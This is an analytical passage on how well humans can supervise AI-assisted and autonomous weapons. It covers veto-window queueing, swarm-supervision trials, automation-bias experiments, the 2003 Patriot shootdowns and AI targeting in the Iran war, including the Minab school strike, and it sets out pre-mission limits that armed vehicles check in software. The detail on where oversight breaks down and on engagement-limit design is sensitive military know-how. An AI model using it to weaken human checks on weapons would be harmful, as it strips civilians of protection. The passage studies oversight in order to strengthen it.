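Here λ is the number of alerts arriving per minute and μ is the number the officer can settle per minute, which is four. The formula assumes that the gaps between alerts and the handling times follow exponential distributions, in which short times are common and long ones rare. With three alerts a minute and a limit of half a minute, the share is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39%.

| Alerts per minute | Share of time the officer is busy | Average time from alert to decision | Settled within 30 seconds |
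|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 20 seconds | 78% |
| 2 | 50% | 30 seconds | 63% |
| 3 | 75% | 60 seconds | 39% |
| 3.5 | 88% | 120 seconds | 22% |

Three alerts a minute leave the officer free a quarter of the time on average, but this time comes when there are no alerts, and the officer can't save it for the next rush. Someone who looked only at the average might add another vehicle by mistake. Five vehicles at the fan-out limit would be worse still, because they would keep the officer busy every second even if no two needed attention at once.

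Combat also tends to produce alerts in clusters. If six arrive together and each takes 15 seconds to settle, the officer finishes the last one after 90 seconds. With a 30-second veto window, four of the six decisions would come too late, even though the officer's average workload for the hour would be only 2.5% if nothing else happened.

Research on robots often reports averages of this kind. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) measured how often a person had to help one robot with tasks such as handling a test tube, then estimated that ten robots would take up 8.5% to 31% of one operator's time. It warns that these averages do not show the most alerts that could arrive at once or the longest an alert could wait.

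The same arithmetic applies to plans. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives the condition for a real review as V × L ≤ C, meaning the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the reviewers' time. The DASH 2 tools that produced the most options generated more than 6,000 an hour, which left a lone reader about 0.6 seconds for each. At 15 seconds each, reading an hour of one tool's output would take 25 hours. Nobody needs to read all 300 options for every problem, but a reader who looks at only the top five is relying on the software's ranking of the other 295.

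Reviewers without enough time may also become more lenient. *Flow-by-Flow* cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after a promotion. Once promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid. Patent review is very different from military command, but the research shows that cutting review time can lead to more approvals instead of a visible backlog.

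### What silence means

If the officer doesn't answer an alert in time, the vessel can't fire when the officer is in the loop, but it can when the officer is on the loop. In Baum and Laux's terms, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) uses, the officer's contribution is necessary in the first case and only corrective in the second.

Suppose the vessel's software proposes 100 shots, 90 at real launchers and ten at other vehicles, and the officer has 30 seconds to answer each one. If the proposals arrive at three a minute, the officer fails to reach about 61 in time. Assume, generously, that the officer judges the other 39 correctly. If the software is set to fire when the officer hasn't answered, it fires about six shots at the wrong vehicles. If it is set to hold fire instead, the force loses about 55 shots at real launchers.

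A wrong shot may destroy an ambulance or a friendly vehicle, use up a missile the convoy needs, or start a fight that the government wanted to avoid. A missed shot may let a launcher sink a ship in the convoy. On these numbers, forbidding the shot is better only if a wrong shot does more than nine times as much harm as a missed one. That could easily be true when the trucks are passing a school and false when a missile is already flying towards a crowded ship. The balance also depends on the software's accuracy. If only half of the proposed shots were right, forbidding them would block as many right shots as wrong ones.

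A single default for the whole force when a supervisor does not respond would therefore be hard to justify. Without a response, a commander could allow fire at incoming missiles over open sea but forbid it against vehicles on land. Some actions also have a milder default, such as having the vessel keep tracking the truck and ask again, or moving the aircraft closer for a better image.

Silence is also ambiguous. The officer may have studied the alert and been content to let the shot go, or may never have seen it. A system that treats both as consent will record them identically, so an investigator could later find a hundred strikes recorded as supervised that nobody had looked at. Requiring the officer to press "seen" would separate the two cases but add about a second per alert. It would also help the vessel distinguish a busy officer from a broken link, for which it has a separate default.

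Requiring approval doesn't fully solve the problem. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* points out that a person who routinely approves every item provides no oversight. If too many good shots are blocked because no one approved them, commanders will press officers to approve faster, and the officer with 0.6 seconds per option will start to approve without reading.

### One commander and a hundred robots

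The most ambitious field evidence on supervision comes from DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which planned for teams of up to 250 small air and ground robots in towns. Normal military practice was at least one operator per uncrewed aircraft, according to *GURU* (2026). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) describe the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

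The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a miniature of the training town. When the commander gave an order such as "surveil this building", software chose suitable robots nearby. Much of the mission followed a plan written beforehand, and the commander started each phase by pressing a virtual button. The robots found their own routes and could replace one another when batteries ran low. In the main outdoor shifts, the team had between 81 and 93 physical robots and 30 to 125 simulated ones.

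Every five seconds, software estimated the commander's workload on a scale of 0 to 100 from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Over twelve shifts, 377 of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 3%, reached that level. Overload was much more common during a 35-minute period on 16 November, when visitors came to watch and the team tried to keep as many robots moving as possible. In that period, 70 of 432 estimates, or 16%, showed overload.

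The longest period of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. It came the next day, when the radio network kept failing and the team was restarting the system with only 30 simulated robots. The number of vehicles seems to have mattered less than the breakdown. Later in that shift, position and status data stopped reaching the commander's display just as the physical robots launched in high winds, and one type of drone began falling from the sky. The commander began ordering those drones home about six minutes after the launch, once the data had returned.

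In Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams says that three to five minutes of overload is acceptable because it doesn't last, and that the commanders never felt unable to continue. That is reasonable for a three-hour search of a town but less reassuring for weapons, because a supervisor overloaded for four minutes could face twelve successive 20-second veto windows in that time.

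The "yes" also needs qualifying. Both commanders had helped to build the system and used it for hours every week. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a model's average for visual workload, which was probably a large part of the job. The commander also had help from people who watched for safety hazards, changed batteries and ran the software that passed on the orders. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes how another OFFSET team divided the human work into five roles. Its commander followed the situation without directly commanding the robots, while an operator turned the plan into tactics and an engineer watched the network and the health of individual machines.

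The workload scores, whether high or normal, also don't show how good the commander's judgement was or how many wrong actions the commander would have noticed. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team in a DARPA tunnel and cave exploration contest that allowed each team one supervisor. The team had planned for very little human involvement, but its supervisor then noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong type or location for the objects they found. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, which left less attention for these checks, even though they had proved useful.

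Newer experiments suggest that one person can supervise fewer machines when they have to know what individual machines are doing. In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), six professional drone pilots supervised simulated building inspections with up to 15 drones, also on a miniature 3D map. The pilots understood the mission well with five to ten drones, but with more than that they mostly reacted when something went wrong. When a pilot took manual control of one drone, the others carried on, held their position or flew home by default, which is harmless in a building inspection.

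The size of the fleet can also change during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, showed 34 people seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to name its colour and rate their workload. After a small drop in the number of drones, their workload tended to stay higher than it would have been with no change. An increase of eight or more drones made them less accurate. An officer who suddenly takes over a colleague's vehicles might have the same trouble, although software could report a missing drone and the participants had no orders to give.

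OFFSET's figure of a hundred and the pilots' figure of five to ten are compatible because they describe different jobs. The OFFSET commander directed groups and mostly left individual robots alone. An officer deciding whether to stop one vessel from firing at one truck has to understand that vessel's situation, so the lower figure is the better guide to how many armed vehicles one person could supervise. Even that may be too high, because the pilots did not have to decide whether to stop any shots.

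### Ways to gain time

The queue example roughly compares the main remedies. Each row starts from three alerts a minute, an average of 15 seconds per alert and a 30-second window.

| Change | Alerts settled in time |
|---|---|
| None | 39% |
| Software shows only one alert in three | 78% of those shown |
| Two officers, each with half of the alerts | 71% |
| Two officers taking alerts from one shared queue | 82% |
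| Window extended to 60 seconds | 63% |
| Window extended to 120 seconds | 86% |

The percentage overstates the benefit of what looks like the easiest improvement, showing only the exceptions. The officer now settles about 0.8 alerts a minute in time, down from about 1.2, so people judge fewer actions than before and the filter decides the rest. That is acceptable if the hidden alerts are routine matters such as low fuel, but not if the filter hides any shot with a confidence above 95%, because an ambulance labelled "launcher, 98%" would never reach the officer. Removing expired alerts is a safer way to save time, because it keeps the officer from spending 15 seconds studying a shot the vessel has already fired.

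Grouping vehicles reduces the number of things an officer has to supervise. An officer who can manage five vehicles might manage 25 in five groups, if each group needs no more attention than one vehicle. In *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, Perkins (2025) found in experiments that large teams need this kind of control, but that it makes individual machines harder to observe and direct. A mistaken order to a group also goes to five vehicles instead of one.

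Supervising vehicles as a group also requires trusting the software to choose them. One OFFSET commander felt "red lined" when that trust failed. The software would assign real and simulated drones to the same task, and launching a real one by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. To avoid this, the commander had to pick out the simulated drones by hand, losing the advantage of supervising a group.

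Extra officers help most if they share one queue, because whoever is free can then take the next alert. But even an unlimited number of officers would settle only 86% of the alerts in time, because in this example an officer sometimes needs more than 30 seconds to settle a single alert. Officers also have to avoid giving the same vehicle conflicting orders. In OFFSET's final shift, two commanders split the town into east and west, and the one whose workload the team measured never reached overload. Neither could see the other's orders until they were sent. Towards the end, both were sending robots to the east side and had to coordinate by talking.

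Slower engagement gives an officer more time without requiring more staff, but it may also give the target time to attack or escape. In the earlier example, the launcher's crew needed six minutes to stop, fire and drive away, and better software let the defenders strike in five. Extending the veto window by a minute would use up that advantage. The officer could recover some of the time by sending the aircraft for a closer look before the software proposes a shot. That isn't possible against a missile flying at 300 metres a second, which covers 15 kilometres in 50 seconds. A two-minute veto window would outlast the missile's flight, so the commander has to decide beforehand whether the system should fire if the officer doesn't respond.

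## Whether supervisors catch the machine's mistakes

A supervisor who has time to stop a bad strike still has to notice that it is bad. In the harbour example, the officer could have the full 20 seconds, look at a picture of an ambulance labelled "launcher, 98%", and still allow the strike because the software has been right all morning. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The officer's mistake is an error of commission, which means acting on wrong advice. Overlooking a real launcher because the software raised no alert would be an error of omission.

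The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of one's own judgement, and it can be just as deadly. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded a climbing aircraft transmitting a civilian code, but crew members reported a diving fighter. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) treats this as a case of people overriding a machine that was right. Teaching officers to be more suspicious of software could therefore prevent some accidents but cause others.

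### Rare errors and fading skills

Good software makes few errors, and people are bad at spotting rare events. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer move around a dial in regular steps for two hours and report the occasional double step. They began to miss more of the double steps within the first half hour. People miss rare targets even without a long watch. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered pictures for tools missed about 7% of them when half the pictures contained one, but about 30% when only one in a hundred did.

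Improving the software can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If the last 200 "launcher" labels were correct, the officer may think it a waste of time to check the next one carefully.

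Supervisors may also lose skill gradually. An officer who spends a year approving the software's plans gets little practice at making them, and may be less able to take over when the software fails. Some of the best recent evidence of this kind of loss comes from medicine. In a 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22% of examinations, down from 28% before it was introduced. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. It also measured a visual skill, and skill at planning battles may fade faster or slower.

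### Identifying aircraft with an AI's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task. It surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Michael Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented Directive 3000.09 in 2023.

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten test rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. They gave an answer, saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers described the source as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random, and some rounds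 had none.

Reliance on the AI rose with people's background in AI, then levelled off. Those who knew least were slightly averse to it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and those with the most background came closest to relying on it the right amount. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could make them worse at supervising. The evidence on the most knowledgeable group is weaker than the sample size suggests, because only 25 of the 9,000 people answered the survey's factual questions about AI correctly.

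Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were aged 25 or younger and had been to university.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong (adjusted estimate) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Changed answer after advice from a well-tested source | 8.5% | 11.7% |
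| Changed answer after advice from a source still in testing | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. They also paid attention to how well tested the source was, which the public hardly did. These results are encouraging for military training, though training may not be the cause. The public's practice score of 52% was barely better than guessing between two answers, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, so skill at the task doesn't seem to explain all of it. The cadets also took the survey three years later than the public, after chatbots had become common.

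The true rate of algorithm aversion is unclear, because the reported figure seems to include many people who agreed with the AI from the start. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of rounds, far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But only about half of the advice was correct, so 45% of all rounds would be roughly 90% of the rounds with correct advice. The study counted advice as followed only when someone switched answers, and cadets who could identify most aircraft unaided would already have agreed with the AI in many of those rounds. The paper describes a filter for rounds in which the AI and the person disagreed, but it counts 516 rounds for the cadets. That is nearly all of the roughly 524 easy rounds in which they would have seen AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions).

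Tasks like this leave out much of what makes supervision hard. The cadets' survey took a median of 12 minutes, so nobody got bored or tired, and no lives depended on their answers. The correct answer was visible in the easy rounds, whereas a blurred image of a truck may give no clear answer. The experiment also could not measure errors of omission. The most important limitation is that the advice was wrong half of the time. An army would withdraw a system that bad, and the research on rare errors suggests that people would catch a smaller share of the mistakes if the system were wrong 3% of the time. Real officers do have some advantages, because they can know their equipment well, consult colleagues and ask for another look.

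A survey of individuals also can't show what an organisation teaches its staff to do. Kahn and colleagues note that official procedures could instruct people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. In that case the fault would lie with the commanders who wrote the procedures.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Procedures of that kind contributed to two accidents in the 2003 invasion of Iraq involving Patriot, an American ground-based system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Patriot's software tracks and classifies objects, and in automatic mode it can also launch interceptors.

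On the night of 22–23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The battery's crew saw the symbol for such a missile heading straight at them. They sent the electronic challenge that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

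The British accident report, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, found several causes:

- The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad. They covered many missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might have had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed without its crew knowing.
- The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
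- The crew's training had stressed reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had covered generic threats more than false alarms.

The report also concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew believed a missile was about to hit them, so waiting would have been a hard choice.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over central Iraq and killed its pilot, Nathan White. This time the system had reported an incoming ballistic missile. By then, Patriot units were keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, the officer in charge ordered the launchers made ready but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The people who readied them did not realise that they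 had taken the last human step before launch, whereas the crew in the Tornado case had a minute to think and made the wrong decision.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a report released in 2005. The system did its main job well, engaging nine ballistic missiles successfully. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in a region with some 60 Patriot batteries, which created millions of opportunities to misjudge a friendly aircraft. Even a very rare fault was therefore likely to kill someone. The board blamed unreliable electronic identification, poor sharing of the air picture, and a largely automatic way of operating. That way of operating suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired few missiles and many friendly aircraft were flying.

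Horowitz and Kahn similarly describe a cascade of human and machine failures, and say that an established practice of defaulting to the automatic settings contributed to it. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, with changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the response, argued in 2017 that supervising such a system takes more expertise than routine drills can build.

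The crews' behaviour fits automation bias, but the crew that shot down the Tornado did make the check available to them. The result misled them, probably because the aircraft's equipment was broken. Supervisors need independent evidence as well as scepticism.

### AI targeting in the Iran war

AI-supported targeting has been used on a much larger scale in the Iran war. The American campaign, Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February 2026. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them. Palantir's Maven combines satellite images, radar data and other intelligence. It also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

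The most quoted figure for Maven's output is about 1,000 suggested targets on the first day. Citing earlier reports, The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* attributes the suggestions to Claude working inside Maven. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, so the suggestions more likely came from the combined system.

A thousand suggestions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't show how long people had to check each suggestion, since many reviewers worked in parallel and some targets had been on American lists for years. It also doesn't show how many suggestions led to strikes. The time people spent on review would be far more useful for judging supervision, but the public figures don't include it.

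There is better evidence that the software saves labour. Before the Iran war, twenty people using Maven in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand, according to Kahn and colleagues. In the Iran war, information that used to take hours or days reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said that people keep the final decision on targets, according to The Independent's *Concerns raised over US military ‘using AI’ in Iran war* (2026). His statement does not establish how closely they check those targets.

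In Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%, according to Air Force Times. These figures predate the war by about two years and may understate the current software's accuracy, but they show why analysts were expected to check its output at the time.

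#### A tool credited with saving aircraft

The clearest reported benefit was faster warnings to aircrew. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, told senators in May that a small team had built a tool on the first day of the war to protect Reaper drones and other aircraft from Iranian threats. The tool converts top-secret intelligence to a lower classification and sends it to cockpits and ground control stations. Seck (2026) reports in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury* that this takes two to three seconds, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for human operators. Conley said the change put "humans on the loop, instead of in the process the whole time".

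Conley said the command had data indicating that the tool had saved many aircraft over 60 days, but didn't give the number or explain how the command estimated it. The claim is still plausible, because a Reaper flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 100 kilometres in 20 minutes. Under the old process, a warning could arrive long after the aircraft had flown into range of a missile battery.

The tool is also a good candidate for light supervision because many of its errors would do little harm. A false warning usually leads to a detour, and a crew can turn back once they learn the threat wasn't there. More serious errors are missed threats, which could give crews false confidence, and secrets passed to people not cleared to see them. A missile strike on the wrong target can't be undone, so Conley's result gives little support for supervising strikes in the same way.

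### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. American officials have not released the findings of their investigation, so this account relies on leaks about it and on other reporting.

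The preliminary finding was that the United States had made a targeting mistake. The school building had once been part of a neighbouring base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that officers at Central Command created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, which still labelled the building as a military target.

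There were at least two warnings before the strike. An analyst flagged the changes at the site in 2019, but the note never reached the targeting database, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised by The Decoder. The Pentagon's target-development platform also displayed alerts for users to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* gives the fullest account.

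The evidence so far points to human error in identifying the school. Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, said analysts had missed public information about the school and subtle changes in satellite images. The base was a "deliberate" target, the kind that staff select well in advance. Albergotti reports that the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets. Software that compares old and new images could have detected the new walls and separate entrance, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for that comparison.

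This account dates from less than three weeks after the strike and relies largely on unnamed people, some of whom may have had reason to defend the military or its software. The New York Times reported that investigators had considered whether AI was to blame, and Central Command declined to discuss AI's role with The Washington Post (2026). None of these reports establishes whether Maven ranked the site or recommended a weapon for it, or whether Claude summarised any documents about it. Software can repeat an old human error without adding a new one, and a wrong label copied into a new program can look as if someone has recently checked it.

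Critics make the broader claim that fast AI-supported targeting encourages people to skip checks. The reports of expediency give this some support, because commanders wanted targets quickly and had tools to process them quickly. But commanders rushed at the start of wars long before AI. Records of how long reviewers spent on the school, compared with targets in earlier campaigns, would help settle the question.

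Other critics blame policy. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which would be a fault with or without AI. NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* notes that Hegseth had sharply cut the Pentagon office that Congress created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. That office might have questioned the target, but no published finding shows that it would have.

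If the reports about the alerts are right, people trusted a stored label and dismissed a correct warning from the same family of systems, which doesn't fit the usual picture of automation bias. The warning gave the age of the evidence, which a supervisor needs to know when a building may have changed its use. But commanders could click past the alert, so it helped only if they had the time and inclination to act on it. A system that refused to release the coordinates until someone had looked at a recent image would have been slower but safer.

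The final official account is overdue, and Associated Press (2026) noted in July that more than 120 days had passed without one. Cohen reports that the investigating officer submitted findings to Central Command in April, and that the military had not ordered the more thorough intelligence review that usually follows a notable strike. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace that review, and that the failures went back years. President Trump said, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

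### Ukraine

Ukraine has years of experience with software that speeds up military decisions. Its forces use systems such as Delta, GIS Arta and Kropyva to combine sensor reports and recommend actions, according to Kahn and colleagues. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told American lawmakers that AI had cut the time for some decisions from hours to minutes. The Pentagon reports a similar effect from Iran, but neither account shows how the error rate changed as decisions got faster.

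Autonomy on Ukrainian drones often covers only the last part of an attack. A pilot picks a target on the video feed, and software keeps the drone aimed at it after jamming cuts the link. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in 2025 that this could raise the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to about 70–80%. But once the link is lost, which may be only seconds before impact, nobody can call the drone off if a civilian car pulls up beside the target.

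Letting the software find targets by itself is much less reliable. Matviyuk, who develops drones at the Ukrainian company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian developer's view that the Minab strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. This caution is more credible because drone companies have a commercial interest in promoting autonomy.

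On 24 August 2026 The New York Times published an article by Andrew Kramer headlined "A Drone Killed Three Ukrainians. It Was Guided Entirely by A.I." If the headline is accurate, no supervisor had a chance to catch a mistake in that attack. One attack can't show how common such weapons are or how often they hit the wrong people.

### The September 2026 hearing and the military's case

Kramer's article went into the record of a hearing on 16 September 2026 before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives that examines human rights but doesn't write laws. The commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, none representing the Pentagon. They came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the University of Massachusetts Boston and Mysyshyn's institute.

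*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes Mysyshyn as saying that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and intervene before it did harm. In many cases, she said, the person who makes the final decision lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software.

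The claim is partly right, since a record of approval looks the same for a careful officer as for one who approves everything. But approval can still be useful, since the cadets who saw wrong advice rejected or ignored most of it. The share of wrong recommendations that real supervisors stop would be much stronger evidence of control than the fact that they have an approval button.

Some critics want more than better supervision. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions.

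The military's reply starts from how poorly people did the work before. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, told the House Armed Services Committee in May that intelligence analysts typically spent sixteen-hour days watching drone video for tiny signs of a threat. Project Maven began as a way for software to search the video and direct analysts to the moments that mattered. Mackworth's watchers got worse within half an hour, so analysts watching for sixteen hours must have missed a great deal. Hegseth made a broader case to senators in April, saying that AI gave an advantage in "domain awareness, targeting cycles, you name it", according to Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026).

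Minab can also support the case against a moratorium. If people missed a school that image-comparison software or an internet search could have found, a moratorium might remove a useful check along with a source of error. Software that warns against a strike seems safer to adopt quickly than software that proposes one, because a false alarm usually just causes delay, while a mistaken proposal can kill people. A broad ban on AI as a basis for targeting decisions might not distinguish between these uses.

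Stanley's argument is strongest when commanders spend the time the software saves on checking, and much weaker when they use it to attack more targets. Jack Shanahan, Project Maven's founding director, acknowledged to Albergotti the danger of "becoming overly reliant on machine outputs and short-circuiting critical human review".

### What happens when the pace doubles

An invented example shows how much that choice matters. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations in a day, 30 of them wrong, and a supervisor catches half of the wrong ones and lets 15 through. If the software doubles its output, the supervisor has half as long for each recommendation. Suppose the share of errors caught also halves, from 50% to 25%.

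| | Recommendations | Wrong | Caught | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pace | 1,000 | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Double the pace, double the supervisors | 2,000 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Double the pace, half the checking time | 2,000 | 60 | 15 | 45 |
| The same, with software wrong 1% of the time | 2,000 | 20 | 5 | 15 |

Doubling the pace triples the number of wrong recommendations that get through, from 15 to 45. The supervisor works just as hard and still catches 15 errors, so the supervisor's own record would not show the change. To keep the number that get through at 15, the software's error rate would have to fall from 3% to 1%.

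The relationship between time and errors caught is probably not a straight line. If the most obvious errors take only a moment to spot, halving the time might cut the share caught to about 30%, and 42 of the 60 errors would get through. If checking requires opening a second image that takes longer to load than the time available, the supervisor might let nearly all 60 through. The last row of the table is also optimistic, because it assumes people catch the same share of errors when errors are a third as common.

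Wrongly rejected recommendations matter too. Suppose that, at the original pace, the supervisor also rejects 5% of the 970 correct recommendations, or about 49. Only 15 of the day's 64 rejections would then be justified. Units in the field would see that about three in four rejections were wrong and would press for fewer, even though the rejections had stopped 15 strikes on the wrong targets.

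## Commanding by limits set before the mission

When software makes recommendations faster than a supervisor can check them, more mistakes get through. The main alternative to judging each action as it happens is for the commander to decide before the mission what the machines may do, and for software to check every action against those limits. The commander then has hours to think instead of 20 seconds, but must decide before knowing what the machines will encounter.

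### Six limits that software can check

A checkable limit compares something a vehicle can measure with a number or a list. For example, software can test whether the camera shows anyone within 150 metres of the target, but it can't test an instruction such as "avoid harming civilians".

An area is a list of map coordinates that form a closed boundary. To test whether a truck is inside, the software draws a line outwards from the truck and counts how many times the line crosses the boundary. An odd number means the truck is inside. The truck's position is an estimate, so the commander should add a margin. If the position error has a standard deviation of 10 metres, a truck that appears 30 metres inside a straight boundary has about a one-in-700 chance of being outside. A vehicle needs one area for its own movements and another for its targets.

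A duration is a start and end time that the vehicle checks against its own clock. The end time should apply to impact, not launch. If a missile takes 20 seconds to arrive and the permission ends at 15:45, the last allowed launch is at 15:44:40.

A target type is a list of classes that the classifier can report, with a minimum confidence for each. This gives little protection against misidentification when real targets are rare. Suppose one truck in 200 on the coast road is a launcher, and the classifier labels 98% of launchers and 2% of other trucks as launchers. Among 200 trucks, it would flag about one launcher and four others, so only a fifth of its launcher labels would be right. If a second, independent sensor with the same error rates had to agree, that share would rise to 92%.

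A limit on the number of engagements requires a counter, and a shared counter fails when the vehicles lose contact. If three armed vehicles are allowed two strikes in total and lose contact before making any, each still counts two remaining, and together they could make six. The commander can avoid this by giving each vehicle its own share of the strikes beforehand. A vehicle that passes its share to another should delete its own copy before sending, so that a lost message reduces the total number of strikes available instead of increasing it. The order also has to define whether two missiles fired at one truck count as one engagement or two.

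A force level can be a list of permitted weapons and a distance around the target that must be clear of people. Suppose a missile's fragments are dangerous out to 100 metres, the latest image may be 10 seconds old, and the missile takes 20 seconds to arrive. A person walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 45 metres in those 30 seconds, so the clear distance must be at least 145 metres, and more if people might run.

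The last limit is a condition under which the vehicle must return to the human for a decision. It has to specify the trigger, what the vehicle does while it waits, and what counts as an answer. For example, if anyone comes within 150 metres of the target, the vessel keeps tracking but holds fire until the officer gives new permission.

The vessel should fire only if every test passes, and a test it can't carry out should count as a failure. But adding tests also blocks more shots that should have gone ahead. If each of 30 tests wrongly fails 1% of the time, independently of the others, together they block about a quarter of those shots.

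### One order for three vehicles

Suppose the harbour commander's order is to destroy launchers on the coast road before they can fire at the convoy, keep two missiles in reserve, and finish before school ends at four o'clock. For the three vehicles, it might become:

| Limit | Aircraft | Ground vehicle | Surface vessel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | Over the harbour and coast road, above 500 metres | Within 300 metres of the junction | Stays in a two-kilometre square offshore; strikes only the two kilometres of road in view of the harbour |
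| Duration | Until 18:00 | Until 18:00 | Missiles may land from 14:00 to 15:45 |
| Target type | None | Only a target the officer selects | Launchers, identified by the camera and one other kind of sensor |
| Engagements | None | One for each approval | Two, with one missile each |
| Force level | None | Gun only | Missile only, with nobody within 150 metres |
| Returns to the officer | If it loses sight of a launcher | Before every shot | If anyone comes within 150 metres, or the convoy's sailing time changes |

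The ground vehicle has a human in the loop because it works close to houses. The vessel may fire by itself within its limits, and the officer can stop it as long as the link lasts. An orchestrator could draft this table from the commander's sentence, but the commander still has to check it, because most of the numbers weren't in the sentence. For example, a person or software had to interpret "before school ends" as 15:45.

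The limits also make the vehicles depend on one another. The vessel relies on the aircraft's camera to check whether the road is clear. If the aircraft turns back with an engine fault, the vessel can't complete its tests and has to stop firing.

### People enter the area after approval

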